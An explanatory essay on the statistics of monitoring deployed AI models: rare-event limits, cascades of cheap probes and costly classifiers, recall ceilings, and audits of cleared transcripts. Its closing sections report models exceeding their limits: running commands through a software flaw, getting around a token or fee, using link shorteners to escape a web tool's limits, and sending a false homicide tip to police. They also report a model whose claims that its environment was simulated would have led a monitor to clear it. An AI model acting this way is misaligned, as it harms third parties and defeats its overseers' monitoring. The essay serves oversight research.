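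OpenAI also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, the $3/n$ rule would give a limit of 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues set theirs at 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher. They assumed their search would reliably find a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. At 10 million replies a day, a behaviour just below their limit could occur about 280 times a day. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in GPT-5.1 before release.

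A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This is importance sampling again, so it would miss failures in conversations that nobody thought to sample.

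## Cheap first-stage filters and audits of what they pass

Oversampling risky conversations is one way to decide which cases get a slow, thorough check. A quick tool can also do this by screening every incoming case, and this is probably the best argument for using shortcuts at all. The tool only has to sort cases well enough that the slow check goes where it will do the most good, even if the tool's own answers are sometimes wrong.

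Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of compute per transcript and an AI reviewer uses 1,000. Having the reviewer read 10,000 transcripts takes 10 million units. If the probe reads them all and passes 800 to the reviewer, the total is 810,000. Perhaps only 90 of those 800 are bad, so about nine in ten are false alarms. That rate would be intolerable if each false alarm blocked a user, but here each one only gives the reviewer an extra transcript to read.

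Researchers call this arrangement a *cascade*, and it has a long history in machine learning.

### One threshold or two

The simplest cascade has one threshold. The filter clears every case that scores below it and passes on the rest. A version with two thresholds also lets the filter settle the cases it scores very highly. Write $s(x)$ for the filter's score on a prompt $x$, with a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$:

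$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the expensive model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With $\tau_1 = 0.1$ and $\tau_2 = 0.9$, a prompt that scores 0.03 passes without further checks, one that scores 0.95 is classified as harmful, and one that scores 0.4 goes to the second-stage model. Lowering $\tau_1$ sends more prompts to that model and catches more attacks. Raising $\tau_2$ also sends it more prompts, but mainly lets it overrule false alarms.

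A one-threshold cascade flags a prompt only if the filter and a second model, which uses more compute, both flag it, so it can't catch an attack that the second model would miss. If the filter misses 5% of attacks, the second model misses 2%, and the misses are independent, the cascade misses $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98$, or 6.9%. A two-threshold cascade can do better than the second model alone, because it also flags the prompts that the filter scores as most likely to be attacks, even if the second model would clear them.

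### The Gemini cascade

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter was the probe they had selected, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The expensive stage was a Gemini model instructed to judge the whole prompt.

On their weighted measure of error, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The combination plausibly helps because the two make different mistakes. The probe was better on long attacks, and Flash was better on attacks rewritten as stories. The error rose again when Flash received more prompts than in the best cascade, presumably because it then replaced some of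 the probe's correct answers with wrong ones.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most versions, and Kramár and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the apparent order. They also selected the best version using results on the test prompts, although they had only one setting to vary and doubt that selecting this way matters much. The result is fairly good evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but weak evidence that it beats Flash.

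A lower weighted error also doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks, because the measure gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The paper claims a lower miss rate than the language model's while consulting that model less than 10% of the time, but the graph it cites as evidence shows the weighted error.

Flash did better in the second position than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free. When each model judged prompts alone, Pro had fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more of every kind of attack the researchers tried.

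### Classifiers that reuse the model

Anthropic had studied cheap filters the year before. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to reuse the main model's computation. Their methods included training a linear probe, and copying the model's final layer and retraining only the copy to detect harmful prompts.

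They trained both on about 70,000 invented prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and compared the results with separate classifiers of several sizes. To avoid the problem with ordinary AUROCs, they measured recall only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low end. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter the size of the main model. The better linear probes matched a classifier about 2% of the main model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

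They then used each method as the filter in a one-threshold cascade, with a classifier as large as the main model behind it. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the cost depends on $f$, the share of harmless prompts that the filter passes on:

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of filter} + f \times \text{cost of large classifier}$$

The best filters cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. Which filter is best depends on the budget. This is how many harmless prompts each could pass on if the whole cascade had to cost 5% as much as the large classifier:

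| Filter | Cost of the filter | Harmless prompts it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Separate small classifier | 2% | 3% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer is the more accurate filter, but it uses up most of the budget before the large classifier has read anything. Below 5%, the probe did best. (The costs of the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.)

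Some of the cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Since a one-threshold cascade can't catch attacks that the large classifier misses, the gain must come from fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues think the filter removed many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, and few harmful ones.

That explanation may not hold once people attack the filter itself. The human attackers whose prompts appear in the test were targeting other Claude models and knew nothing about these classifiers. Someone who finds a wording that the probe confidently scores as harmless gets past the whole cascade, however good the large classifier is. Kramár and colleagues cite this study and Anthropic's January 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse with little compute, but they report that their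 own methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### The ceiling on recall

The same limit applies when nobody is attacking. Of all the truly bad cases, let $b$ be the share that the filter flags outright, $e$ the share it passes on, and $c$ the share it clears. If the expensive model has recall $r$ on the cases it reads, then

$$\text{overall recall} = b + e\,r \;\le\; b + e = 1 - c$$

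If the filter clears half of the bad cases, overall recall can't exceed 50%. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts, of which the filter flags 10, passes on 40 and clears 50:

| Recall of the expensive model on what it reads | Bad transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 46 |
| 100% | 50 |

Replacing a 90% reviewer with a perfect one catches four more transcripts. Keeping the 90% reviewer but lowering $\tau_1$ until the filter clears only 20 catches 27 more ($10 + 70 \times 0.9 = 73$). The second change is often a better use of money, but a team that studies only the transcripts its reviewer reads has no reason to consider it, because the system appears to have 90% recall on those transcripts.

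The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini would be a bad filter. If most of the attacks it missed also scored below a cascade's lower threshold, the cascade would never send them to Flash. Similarly, researchers can use a reliability score to choose which attribution patching estimates to check, but they could miss a bad estimate that got a good score.

### How many cleared transcripts to read

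Somebody therefore has to read a sample of what the filter cleared. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the tool flagged 60 and left 9,940 unflagged, of which 50 were bad. If auditors read 500 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they will find

$$500 \times \frac{50}{9{,}940} \approx 2.5$$

bad ones on average. Each bad transcript has about a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 50 stay out is about $0.95^{50}$, or 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the auditors learn that the tool is missing things.

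The audit gives only a rough estimate of how many transcripts the tool missed. Suppose it finds three. Scaling up gives an estimate of 60 missed transcripts, and since the tool caught 50, its estimated recall is about 45%. But with only three found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 missed transcripts to about 173, so recall could be anywhere from 22% to 80%.

A developer can also work backwards from the claim they want to make. Let $U$ be the number of unflagged transcripts and $n$ the number the auditors read. If $M$ bad ones remain, the chance that the audit finds none of them is about $(1 - n/U)^M$. Setting this to 5% gives

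$$n \approx U\left(1 - 0.05^{1/M}\right)$$

which is close to $3U/M$ when $M$ is large, the $3/n$ rule again. The table gives the audit sizes for the example, where the tool caught 50 bad transcripts.

| Claim about recall | Number of misses to rule out | Transcripts to read, finding none bad |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 51 or more | 570 |
| At least 80% | 13 or more | 2,050 |
| At least 90% | 6 or more | 3,910 |
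| At least 95% | 3 or more | 6,280 |

These sizes are minimums because they are enough only if the audit finds no missed transcripts. A tool that missed only three transcripts, for a recall of 94%, would fail the 2,050-transcript audit about half the time. A developer who expects a few misses should plan to read more transcripts and estimate how many the tool missed.

An audit has to read a fifth of the pile to support a claim of 80% recall, but that share shrinks as the pile grows. With a million transcripts and the same proportions, the tool would catch 5,000 bad ones, and the audit would have to rule out 1,250 or more misses. That takes about 2,400 transcripts, or 0.24% of the pile. An audit has to read a larger share when there are few bad cases. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six behind Anthropic's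 July incidents.

### Reading more near the threshold

Auditors can find more misses by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 940 of the 9,940 unflagged transcripts are in that group and include 40 of the misses, while the other 9,000 got low scores and include 10.

To keep the estimate honest, the auditors have to weight what they find. If a transcript had probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ transcripts like it, so

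$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{bad transcripts found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If they read 250 from each group, a bad transcript from near the threshold counts as 3.8 and one from the low-scoring group counts as 36. Here are four ways to spend 500 readings:

| Read near the threshold | Read among low scores | Bad transcripts found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
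| 47 (purely random) | 453 | 2.5 | 31 |
| 250 | 250 | 10.9 | 21 |
| 400 | 100 | 17.1 | 31 |
| 500 | 0 | 21.3 | always leaves out the 10 low scorers |

Splitting the readings evenly finds four times as many misses as random sampling and gives a better estimate. Reading 400 near the threshold finds even more misses, but the estimate is no better than a random sample's, because a single miss found by chance among the low scores counts as 90 misses.

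The audit in the last row is the dangerous one because it would look the most productive, yet the auditors would never see a transcript that the filter had confidently cleared. A developer who wants examples to retrain the filter can reasonably read mostly transcripts that score near the threshold, but one who wants to measure the filter's recall also has to read low scorers, even though nearly all of them will be harmless. Developers can't calculate the ideal split in advance because it depends on where the misses are, so an even split is a sensible start.

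### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

After Anthropic found the January incident that its July search had missed, it ran a much larger cascade. The first stage, a scan that used little compute, checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

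Finding the four known incidents is only a small test of the filter's recall. A search with a recall of only 47% would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a filter that misses half of such cases. The four are also not a random sample, because earlier searches had already found most of them. A random audit wouldn't add much. If auditors read 10,000 of the 472 million cleared transcripts and found nothing, there could still be about 140,000 bad ones. For events this rare, the case for the filter has to rest on its design. An attack on an outside system is likely to leave a web address or something similar in the transcript, so looking for these, as this filter does, is better than looking for suspicious language.

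The reviewing model can fail too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run finishes, and they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to accept the claim and conclude that nobody was being harmed. If this monitor had been the reviewer, passing it the transcript would have achieved nothing. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

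### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes another set of cases. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee to reach data, used link shorteners to escape a web tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and reports minimal real-world impact.

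Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, submitted a police form for tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

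The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. Police date Anthropic's notification to October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, while Anthropic's report gives October 8. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic found the October cases during a review of model activity begun in July. Anthropic therefore seems to have found them by going back over old records, not through an alarm at the time.

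Anthropic had reported on its search of 481 million transcripts on September 9, almost three weeks before it discovered the tip. The discovery doesn't contradict that report, because the search ruled out only cases as serious as the four incidents, and it may not have covered this run. A simple scan for web addresses would very likely have flagged the run, because a run that visits random webpages is full of them. The reviewer would have had the harder task of recognising that an ordinary form submission was a false statement to the police. The real-time classifier that Anthropic described in August might also have missed the false statement, because it looks for models that try to break out of a test environment or get internet access unexpectedly, and this model was supposed to be online.

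Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the October cases in tests. This measures recall only on cases the review had already found, so recall could be perfect even if the review missed most of what happened. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. To confirm that, it will have to look at runs in which the monitors found nothing.
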